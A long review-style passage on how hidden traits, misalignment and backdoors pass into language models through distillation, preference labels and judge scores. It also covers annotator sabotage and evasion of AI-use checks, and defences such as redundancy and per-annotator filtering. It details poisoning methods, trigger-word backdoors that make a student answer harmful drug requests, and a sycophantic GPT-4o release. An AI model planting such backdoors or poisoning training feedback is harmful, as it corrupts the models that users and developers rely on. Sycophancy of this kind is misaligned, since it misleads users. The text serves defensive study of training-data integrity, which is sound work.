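Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used ordinary answers as training data instead of random numbers, which developers seldom use. The teacher model responded briefly to requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, while a system prompt told it to write with a positive sentiment towards a target such as the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns for the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling", and every answer in which another model that had been told about the attack detected the sentiment.

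Students still acquired the sentiment, even when their model family was different from the teacher's. With Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher, the attack succeeded on 74% of test questions for a Llama model when the target was Ronald Reagan and on 40% when it was Catholicism. For a Qwen model, the figures were 96% and 12%. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the special prompt scored zero.

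The explanation may be that the answers contained some readable signs of the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators, both humans and AI judges, could often identify the preference by reading the data. In the pro-British dataset, one answer expresses sympathy with "Oh, love, how dreadful" and another lists "bin liners" among the things that party hosts forget. Neither would look suspicious alone, but thousands of such choices could give a model a British slant. The attack still worked when another model reworded every answer, so it cannot have depended entirely on exact wording.

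Success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, planted backdoors with a near-constant number of documents. The type of request also mattered. Five thousand answers to very open-ended requests made the student name the target more than half the time, while the same number of answers to moderately open-ended requests did so less than 20% of the time.

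### A teacher that scores each word

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token. In its simplest form, the advantage of token $y_i$ is

$$A_i=\log\pi_T(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})-\log\pi_S(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. Self-distillation from users' replies follows the same formula, except that the teacher is the student itself with the reply in its prompt.

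Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, tested whether harmful tendencies pass through this channel. They fine-tuned teachers on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, then used these teachers to train students on harmless everyday requests. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave coherent but harmful or untruthful answers to 6.7% of test prompts. The rate was 57.6% after training on teachers' answers, even though the researchers had removed any harmful ones. It was 67.2% after on-policy distillation, even though the student had trained only on text it had written itself.

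Askin and colleagues tested whether the misalignment arose because the student occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher reinforced it. They filtered out harmful answers before each update, which removed 15–20% of the samples, and the misalignment rate stayed about the same. When maths problems replaced the everyday requests, however, the rate after on-policy distillation was only 24.5%, so the type of data strongly affects how much misalignment the student acquires.

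Another of their tests varied which model wrote the training answers and which model, the teacher, evaluated them. With a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring, the student's average misalignment rate was 52.8% when the teacher had also written the answers and 51.7% when a model misaligned on sports summaries had written them. With the sports model as the teacher, the rates were 16.4% for its own answers and 12.8% for the medical model's. The student's misalignment rate therefore depended far more on the evaluator's defect than on the author's.

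A teacher can introduce new behaviour only so quickly, because the push on a token is proportional to the student's current probability of choosing it, as with the full update in self-distillation. *ErrOPD* (2026), a study of when distillation passes on errors, gives the example of a token with probability 0.2 under the teacher and 0.0007 under the student. The push at each visit is about one-fiftieth of what it would be under a loss without that factor. Behaviour the student already shows occasionally should therefore transfer much faster than behaviour it lacks.

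### One choice between two answers

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (March 2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues limited the signal to preference labels. They had a Qwen model with no special prompt write five continuations of each number list, and used a second copy of the model as the judge. For each continuation, they calculated how much its probability under the judge increased when a system prompt told the judge to love cats. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

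They compared each trained student with a control student whose judge had no preference for any animal. The table shows how often the trained student gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did across 50 multiple-choice questions.

| Target animal | Labels as the judge gave them | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The cat and lion results are clear, because reversing the labels reversed the effect. The method failed with pandas. Magistrali and colleagues also report that a second round of training strengthened the transfer, but it did so only when they fine-tuned the student on the preferred answers. With DPO, the effect shrank in the second round.

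Magistrali and colleagues subtracted the judge's ordinary probabilities to produce these labels, which removed nearly everything that affects a normal judgement, such as formatting, and left little except the preference for cats. When they instead asked the judge which of two answers it preferred, the results were poor. On every question, the student trained on the judge's labels gave cats a lower probability than the student trained on reversed labels, the opposite of what the attack should produce. A judge that already had the preference in its weights did better with lions and pandas, but not with cats.

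Someone can also influence a model without changing an answer or a label. Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, logit-linear selection, chooses pairs from an existing preference dataset. For a prompt $p$ with preferred answer $r^+$ and rejected answer $r^-$, Feng and colleagues give the selection score as

$$w=\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}$$

where $s$ is a system prompt that describes the desired trait. The attacker keeps the pairs with the highest scores, for which $s$ does most to favour the answer that annotators already preferred. Hu and colleagues applied this to a public preference dataset with a prompt that describes an "extremely sycophantic" assistant. DPO on the selected pairs made models from different families more sycophantic. A single human annotator who skips tasks probably sees too few of them to do this, but an AI judge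 that filters a whole dataset could.

Penalising drift from the starting model does not provide reliable protection. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made models harder to poison with flipped labels. Feng and colleagues found the opposite for logit-linear selection, where a higher $\beta$ in DPO increased the transfer of the hidden trait. They suggest that such constraints favour simple changes to the model, and that adopting a general trait is simpler than fitting thousands of unrelated details.

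### A judge's scores alone

In October, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) extended the question to GRPO. For each request, the student writes eight lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.72. The rules exclude the animals' names. A judge whose system prompt or earlier training favours one animal scores each list, and GRPO reinforces the lists that score above average. The judge's only contribution is this score, which is the log-probability it assigns to the list.

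Kim and Choi's experiment had 48 combinations of two students (Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion), two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations because the untrained student broke the rules for lists too often. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, which allows for about one false positive in every 20 positive results. One more combination narrowly missed that threshold.

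Training with any judge shifts a student's preferences somewhat, for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore ran every experiment in pairs. Both students in a pair started with the same weights and prompts, but one had a judge that favoured, say, sloths and the other a judge that favoured lemurs. If $B$ is the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, the transfer is

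$$S=\tfrac12\big(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\big)$$

where $\Delta B$ is the change during training. The effects were small. An $S$ of 0.035 means that the ratio between the two names' probabilities differs between the students by a factor of $e^{0.07}\approx1.07$. If one student were evenly split between sloths and lemurs, the other would favour sloths by about 52 to 48.

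To show that the judge's preference caused the difference, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list in two of the cells. They then removed only the part of the score on which the judges disagreed. The students changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared.

They divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail:

| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Emission | The judge's preference affects its scores |
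| Absorption | The lists it favours are ones that move this student towards the same animal |
| Transfer | The small pushes add up over 80 training steps |
| Behaviour | The change reaches the words the student uses in its answers |

Emission occurred in almost every cell. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and the animal in the prompt also affected whether they favoured larger or smaller numbers. Absorption was more selective. For the first training step, Kim and Choi approximate the transfer as

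$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d(c_i)\,k(c_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d(c_i)$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list $c_i$, and $k(c_i)$ measures how closely making that list more likely is tied to a preference for the first animal. If the judge rewards lists that have no such tie in the student, its preference has no consistent effect.

This explains why the judge's identity matters. Kim and Choi did not establish transfer in any condition when the judge came from the other model family. They also did not establish it in any of the 16 combinations they tried with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, including judges from the student's own family. The larger judges still had detectable preferences, but they favoured different lists. Developers who use a larger model to judge a smaller one may therefore face less risk than the main result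 suggests, although failing to detect an effect does not rule it out.

Behaviour changed much less often than the underlying probabilities. In three cells, all with Qwen, the probability of naming the judge's animal in reply to an open question rose along with the transfer. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells, and the student's choices shifted in two. Neither shift remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and one came from a cell without established transfer.

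Kim and Choi also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, with 40 pairs of runs in each of 12 cells. At the end of training, they found transfer in six cells, but in two of these the student had moved away from the judge's trait. A judge that favoured harshness made a Qwen student more likely to describe itself as harsh. The choices implied by the students' probabilities moved in the judge's direction in three cells, by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi describe this as undesirable traits reaching the student's answers, but they measured the probabilities of prepared statements about the student's manner. They did not show that the student treated users more harshly.

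### Planted backdoors in judges and teachers

An attacker who can tamper with the judge itself doesn't need such faint signals. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 100,000 examples to rate answers from 1 to 5. They poisoned some examples by adding a trigger, such as the letters "cf", and raising the score to the maximum. They also trained the attacker's model to include the trigger in every answer. Poisoning 1% of the judge's data, or about 1,000 examples, tripled the score of the attacker's model.

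Damage increased with the attacker's access. The weakest attacker could add triggers only to examples that already deserved top marks, so every label remained correct. The score still rose by 20%. A malicious annotator could also change the examples' scores but could not choose which examples entered the dataset. An attacker with full control raised the score from 1.5 to 4.9.

BadJudge concerns the evaluation of finished models, and Tong and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrupted scores. In reinforcement learning, a policy would have to produce the trigger by chance before the judge could reward it. The same obstacle weakened Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO. A policy is unlikely to write "cf" by chance, but it could easily happen to write in a particular style, which Tong and colleagues also tested as a trigger.

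A corrupted teacher does not face this obstacle, because it can push the student towards the unwanted behaviour word by word. Fu, Zheng and colleagues planted backdoors in teachers through fine-tuning, then distilled those teachers into clean students (*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, November 2026). The triggers were ordinary but uncommon words. In one example, the student refuses to say where to "order" drugs online but answers when the user writes "procure".

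When 0.5% of the distillation prompts contained the trigger, the attack worked on 31.7–71.7% of harmful requests with the trigger, depending on the models. At 2%, it worked on up to 89.2%. The students never saw the teacher's harmful answers, and the backdoor formed even when the researchers removed harmful text from the students' own answers. On-policy distillation also passed on the backdoor more effectively than older methods, as these results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model show.

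| What the student trains on, with 2% of prompts containing the trigger | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, with the teacher's probabilities | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Teacher's answers and probabilities | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Teacher's answers only | 56.7% | 6.7% |

To locate the signal, Fu and colleagues averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the same request with and without the trigger. The student then learned the same thing from both versions, and the difference in its behaviour almost disappeared. The student had therefore learned the backdoor from how the trigger changed the teacher's probabilities, which nobody could see by reading the training text. These results do not contradict *ErrOPD*, since the students could probably already give harmful answers and only had to become more willing to do so.

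### Critiques as a possible carrier

These studies show that a model's bias can reach a student by routes other than readable content. They do not show that written critiques carry hidden traits, because none of them measures transfer through critiques themselves, and a literature search found no other study that does. Askin and colleagues come closest. Their everyday requests included critiques along with advice, tutoring and summaries, but their main results do not separate the effect of critiques from that of the other three tasks.

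The risk probably depends on how developers use the critiques. If they train a model to imitate an AI critic's text, they repeat Cloud and colleagues' procedure with critiques in place of numbers. Critiques are also fairly open-ended, and *Phantom Transfer* found that open-endedness made transfer easier. If developers convert critiques into scores, Kim and Choi's results are more relevant and suggest a small effect that depends on a close match between judge and student.

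When a student is trained on revised answers, the model that writes the revisions is the more likely source of hidden traits. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment, that model and the student were both versions of GPT-3. Even if a human wrote an honest critique, the revision could carry the reviser's hidden preferences.

In self-distillation, a critique affects training only by changing the student's predictions. A critique with no readable sign of a trait might not change them in any consistent way, but nobody appears to have tested this. If developers instead use a separate model to reread the answers, they are doing on-policy distillation, and that model's defects can pass to the student even if the critique is sound.

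People do not share a base model with the student, so these experiments give no reason to expect subliminal transfer from critiques they write themselves. A malicious annotator could still submit critiques written by a biased model. *Phantom Transfer* suggests that this could work across model families, but also that success depends on the share of the data affected. That share is tiny for an average annotator, but an AI critic could write every critique in a dataset.

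Hidden transfer also works better for broad traits than for specific claims. In the experiments, it mostly passed on general preferences, attitudes and a willingness to give harmful answers, while specific statements became only slightly more probable. An attacker who wants a model to believe that the Harbour hotel has closed would do better to say so openly in a critique.

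## What annotators and users have been observed to do

In the experiments described so far, scripts and researchers simulated the attacker. Evidence about real annotators comes mostly from journalists, who rely on leaked documents, anonymous interviews and company statements.

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two articles about the contractors who help train OpenAI's models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that hundreds of them read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the chatbot's replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter and agree with users. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

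For the second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained more internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. The rules forbid them to use AI in their work, but one contractor saw colleagues do so "all the time", and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One contractor admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

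A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to sabotage. This person sometimes chose between answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

Arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose the contractor compared two answers at a time, choosing at random in half the tasks and picking the worse answer in the rest. Three-quarters of the labels would be wrong. Reversing a reward model's ranking takes a majority of wrong labels, so if everyone else were always right, contractors like this one would have to supply over two-thirds of all labels.

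The admission concerns ratings, which take less work to sabotage than critiques. On a form like HelpSteer3's, the contractor would have had to justify each bad choice in writing. A chatbot removes most of that effort because it can write a plausible defence of either answer in seconds. Contractors who use AI probably just want to finish sooner, but a saboteur could use it in the same way.

A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's critique, even without bad intent, replaces a human critic with an AI critic the developer does not know about. If several contractors use the same chatbot, critiques that look independent may share a mistake.

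### How reviewers look for AI-written work

Some contractors on OpenAI projects review the work of others. Their instructions, which Cox quotes, prohibit GPTZero and other AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to translate a comment or correct its grammar. To decide whether an annotator used AI, they have to judge the overall pattern instead of any single clue. They must not tell annotators why they suspect AI use, since this would help annotators hide it.

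Signs that a contractor has used AI include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. In Slack channels, contractors post examples and ask one another whether AI wrote them, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the extract in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

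Annotators can adapt without knowing exactly what reviewers look for. In 2026, New Scientist investigated the use of AI by people hired to train it, as Benja (2026) reported in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, an article on an Albanian technology site. In a passage reposted by the forum user Infrapink, a worker whom the magazine calls Alice tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing and says, "It's only the sloppiest of users that get caught."

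Another worker, Bob, used AI for tasks on Outlier, an annotation platform that Scale AI owns. Outlier then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. He checked screenshots that a program called Hubstaff took on workers' computers at random intervals. Workers interviewed for The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* also described constant monitoring through Hubstaff. Such screenshots can show a chatbot open in another window, but not one on a phone.

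These checks mostly test whether a person did the work. A contractor who writes a false critique by hand, at a normal speed, would show none of the signs of AI use. A reviewer would have to know the subject or check the critique's claims to catch it, and that takes longer than noticing odd punctuation.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme in which Scale AI supplied training data for Google's AI systems, and reported that even crude spam was hard to control. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts that specialists were supposed to do the work, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the programme with spam, which the documents describe as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

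A former manager who approved contributors' work told Inc. that nobody verified their degrees, even when clients required them. The manager also recalled that Scale AI once assigned the team 800 spammers, who spammed all of its tasks. Some contributors who got caught returned by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Scale AI's guidelines called for excluding or removing people from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Supervisors were also supposed to check suspicious work with ZeroGPT, an AI detector. OpenAI's reviewers may no longer use such detectors.

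Of the three kinds of spam, gibberish is easy to spot and does not push a model in any particular direction. Incorrect information can look like good work, and an AI-written chain of reasoning can be fluent but reach the wrong answer. These two kinds most resemble false critiques, though it is unclear from the documents how much of the spam was feedback on a model's answers. The contributors seem to have wanted easy money, and nothing in the account suggests they were trying to teach Google's models anything in particular.

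Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything went to customers. Both accounts could be largely right, because the former contractors described what people submitted and Scale AI described what it delivered. Landymore speculates that the spam might explain errors in Google's AI Overviews, but gives no evidence that any of it reached a released model. Scale AI also recruited annotators for HelpSteer3, but Inc.'s findings are about work for a different client in an earlier period.

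### The trade in annotator accounts

Removing a dishonest annotator only helps if that person cannot return under another name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier pays according to local wages, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn far more through an account registered in Europe or the United States. Some workers buy such an account, while others do the work for its registered owner and split the pay.

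The reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 people while posing as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for an address and phone number. He began to register an Outlier account through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home and is harder to detect than a VPN. Outlier sent a text message to the Spanish phone and asked for photo identification. The reporters stopped there, so they did not learn whether Outlier would have approved the account. The man claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work.

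Other sellers cheated their customers. One offered an account for $70, then demanded another $30 for a "fraud extension" and another $50 after that. The reporters paid $100 and never received an account.

In a second test, the reporters posed as an account owner in Romania and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. One Kenyan applicant showed them a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner let him keep half. Another offered a team of workers but complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He did not know how Outlier had identified them but was sure the proxies were not the cause.

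An identity check at registration can confirm that someone with valid documents opened the account, but not who writes the critiques later. The provenance record, which lists who wrote each piece of feedback, may therefore name people who never saw the task. A team with several accounts could also judge the same answer more than once while appearing to be separate annotators.

A team of forty accounts with HelpSteer3's average workload would produce roughly 1,400 to 2,300 critiques, or about 0.6% of the dataset. If the platform assigned tasks at random among 7,000 annotators, another annotator working on the same answer as a team member would rarely belong to the team. In a specialised project with only 100 annotators, such as mathematics in Italian, the chance that they did would be about 39%.

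Most people who rent accounts probably want to do acceptable work. The worker with the Canadian account told AlgorithmWatch that submitting poor work gets accounts suspended. A saboteur could also rent an account, but the trade in accounts is not itself evidence of sabotage.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. The company did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection to find suspicious accounts. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that these later checks sometimes work.

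### Reasons for careless and hostile feedback

Working conditions can lead people to give bad feedback even when they have no wish to cheat. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15, conducted by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Median pay was $15 an hour. The union campaigns for these workers, and 160 people cannot represent the whole workforce, but others have also complained about time. A Guardian report, which Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a rater of Google's AI products who had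 to complete dozens of tasks a day in ten minutes each.

In ten minutes, an annotator may be able to choose the better of two answers, but not to check a medical claim and explain in writing what is wrong with it. Annotators in a hurry are likely to comment on tone, length and layout, which need no research. If many do this, a model trained on their critiques will learn more about style than about accuracy.

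The survey also points to a possible motive for sabotage: 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% believed it would replace the respondents themselves. In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) modeled the economic incentives of a worker in this position, who can shirk, cooperate with training, or obstruct it while remaining productive. They started from the standard theory that workers who earn more than they could elsewhere behave well for fear of losing that premium. Suppose the premium is $5 an hour. A worker who expects 2,000 more hours of work has $10,000 to lose, but only $1,000 if the AI will take over after 200 hours. The threat of dismissal then has less effect, and obstructing the training prolongs the job.

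Gans and Landry suggest that workers might obstruct training by withholding context when they diagnose a problem or by leaving unusual cases unlabelled. An annotator could do the same by writing a critique that mentions a small fault but omits a serious one.

Gans and Landry's main real example is open protest rather than secret sabotage. In April 2026, Meta began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens as training data. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it, and Meta had scaled the programme back by June. Gans and Landry model employees who teach an AI to do their own jobs, a situation that contractors who review chatbot answers are not usually in. But they show why a company cannot assume that pay and the threat of dismissal will secure honest feedback.

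### Why nobody knows how common sabotage is

The number of dismissals cannot settle the matter, because it depends both on how many people break the rules and on how many of them get caught. Suppose a project with 10,000 contractors dismisses 200 for using AI. Very different situations would produce that number:

| Contractors who use AI | Share of them caught | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 200 |
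| 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 4,000 | 5% | 200 |

Researchers have tried to measure AI use among online workers, with disputed results. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes an early test in which Swiss researchers had 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarise medical abstracts and found signs of ChatGPT in the summaries. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a more recent study in which Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, concluded that chatbots were not yet a serious problem in surveys.

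Prolific's participants had high approval ratings from earlier work, so they were probably more reliable than average. The political scientist Sean Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in its finding. Outside researchers could not verify the result because Prolific had not given them access to its tool for checking whether answers are authentic. Surveys also differ from annotation, where tasks may take longer, so that a chatbot saves more time.

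Deliberate sabotage is even harder to count, because a false critique can look like an honest mistake and differ only in what the annotator intended. Interviews can reveal intentions, but not how common they are. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters contacted more than 200 data workers and interviewed over 50, but these were not a random sample. The contractor who spoke to Cox is one anonymous person, and neither the article nor its sources connect the false ratings to a change in any released model. Successful sabotage could also go unreported, since the annotator would have good reason to stay silent and the developer might not have noticed it.

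### Users who steered a model without trying

Ordinary users have changed released systems, sometimes on purpose, though the best-documented recent case involved no attack. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours in 2016 after what the company called a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had it posting racist messages. Trolls also sent bad feedback to Meta's later chatbot BlenderBot 3.

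On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

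An invented example shows how such a reward can reverse the direction of training. Suppose flattery costs an answer 0.3 points on the main reward and gains it 0.5 points from users' votes. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the votes 0.1, the net effect is

$$0.9(-0.3)+0.1(0.5)=-0.22$$

and training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is

$$0.6(-0.3)+0.4(0.5)=+0.02$$

and training encourages it slightly. No user has to lie or vote more often. Collecting more votes with the same bias would only make the bias clearer to the model.

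OpenAI released a sycophantic model after its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results and later called this "the wrong call". The checks it required before release did not include a test for sycophancy. The user trial could not have made up for this, since it partly measured the same approval that had helped to cause the sycophancy.

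By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT-4o. It changed the system prompt that night and the next day began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued that using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

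The episode is better evidence than any of the contractors' accounts that feedback can change a model people use, because OpenAI itself linked the change to feedback. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company did not report how the model would have behaved without the votes.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are closer to preference labels than to critiques, but written replies could have a similar effect. A user who enjoys flattery may thank the model warmly for it, and self-distillation on that reply could train the model to flatter other users. OpenAI noticed its model's flattery within days because it affected so many conversations. If users' replies had taught the model a false claim about one small hotel, few people would have seen the claim, and even fewer would have known it was false.

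## Tests of redundancy and of checks on each annotator

A common protection against bad feedback is to have several people judge the same answer. If each annotator is wrong with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

When each annotator is wrong 10% of the time, this gives 2.8%. A majority of five would be wrong 0.9% of the time.

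*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers in 2022 banned a few annotators for very poor work but did not filter the rest by how often they agreed. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checks. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) reports that many major open projects that collect several graded ratings reduce them to "better" or "worse" and in effect average them.

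The figure of 2.8% depends on the mistakes being independent. If three annotators paste the task into the same chatbot, and the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. Suppose instead that a coordinated team controls 10 of the 100 accounts in a specialised project, and the platform assigns three accounts to each task at random. The team will have a majority in 2.6% of tasks. That is close to the 2.8% rate for honest, independent mistakes, but the team's errors all push the model the same way.

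The team is much stronger if it can choose its targets. If annotators can skip tasks, team members could skip everything except answers that mention the Harbour, the hotel in the earlier example. They might then win most of the votes on that hotel while barely changing the error rate of the whole dataset.

### Scoring people instead of messages

Developers can also check each annotator's record. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this at Meta with simulated users who labelled messages "safe" or "unsafe" to train a small classifier. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. Half the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly. In the main test, the other half were "trolls", who flipped 80% of their labels, and the classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%. Removing exactly the trolls' data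 lowered it to 8%, but not to 4%, because less data remained.

A real developer does not know who the trolls are. The researchers therefore split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They could then remove the messages on which model and user disagreed, remove users with too many disagreements, or do both. A fourth method gave each message $x$ a blended score:

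$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over that user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. With $\alpha=0.5$, a doubtful label with $f(x)=0.4$ scores 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.3 if they average 0.2.

The table shows the classifier's error rate when half the users were trolls of one type.

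| Method | Trolls who flip labels | Trolls who label at random | Trolls who mark only unsafe messages, all as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove messages | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove users | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove users, then messages | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Blended score | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that methods that consider the user work best. This held for two of the three such methods against trolls who flipped labels. The third, which only removed whole users, did worse than removing single messages because these trolls also supplied some correct labels. Only 54% of the examples removed by the most accurate method needed to be removed.

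All three user-based methods made the results worse in the last column. The trolls in that column supplied subtle unsafe messages, without swear words, and labelled them all safe. The training data had no correctly labelled messages of that kind, so the model probably had no basis for predicting a different label. An annotator who lies only about a subject that nobody else discusses would have the same advantage.

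The researchers also examined real conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, in which crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality. On a sample of 527 messages, the blended score identified the bad ones better than a score for each message alone. This shows that bad messages tend to come from the same users. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the messages left after filtering.

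Removing annotators affects whose judgement the model learns, and it can change a dataset's verdicts even when nobody is malicious. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, excluded annotators who gave highly inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

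### When liars are the majority

Majority voting fails if most annotators lie, and cross-checking with a model trained on their labels probably does too. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, tried latent class analysis, a statistical method he adapted from essay grading. It uses only the record of which annotator gave which label to which message, not the text of the messages.

The method assumes that messages fall into two clusters, A and B, and that each user has a fixed probability of saying "safe" in each. An algorithm estimates these habits from the messages that users have in common. If a fraction $p_A$ of messages belongs to A and $p_B$ to B, the probability that a message with labels $l_1, l_2, \dots$ belongs to A is

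$$P(A\mid l_1,l_2,\dots)=\frac{p_A\prod_u P(l_u\mid A)}{p_A\prod_u P(l_u\mid A)+p_B\prod_u P(l_u\mid B)}$$

Once the method has identified the pattern in a reliable liar's labels, those labels are as informative as an honest user's. In Ilagan's illustration, 70% of messages are in A. User 1 says "safe" for 91% of messages in A and 14% in B, and User 2 says it for 35% and 73%, respectively. If User 1 calls a message safe and User 2 calls it unsafe, a vote would be tied, but the formula gives a 97% probability that the message is in A, because User 2 usually gets things backwards.

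The labels alone are not enough to identify the safe cluster, because swapping the clusters' names would reclassify every helper as a troll and fit the data equally well. Ilagan assumed that the larger cluster was safe, reasoning that a decent chatbot writes safe messages more than half the time.

He tested the method on 200 real messages with 50 simulated users, five of whom labelled each message. In one scenario, 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels. A majority of five would then be wrong about 98% of the time, but latent class analysis recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. Latent class analysis did badly when 90% of users were lazy and replaced 95% of their labels with random ones, because the labels had little consistency to exploit. Majority voting sometimes did better in that case.

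The method needs a lot of data. Each user labelled 20 messages on average, and in a real system some of these would come from other people's private conversations. The method also needs at least twice as many messages as users, and it has to leave out anyone who always gives the same label. It assumes that users have fixed habits, which is a bigger problem when attacks are targeted. Someone who lies about the Harbour in 1% of tasks and is honest in the rest will look more reliable than a careless colleague who is wrong 10% of the time.

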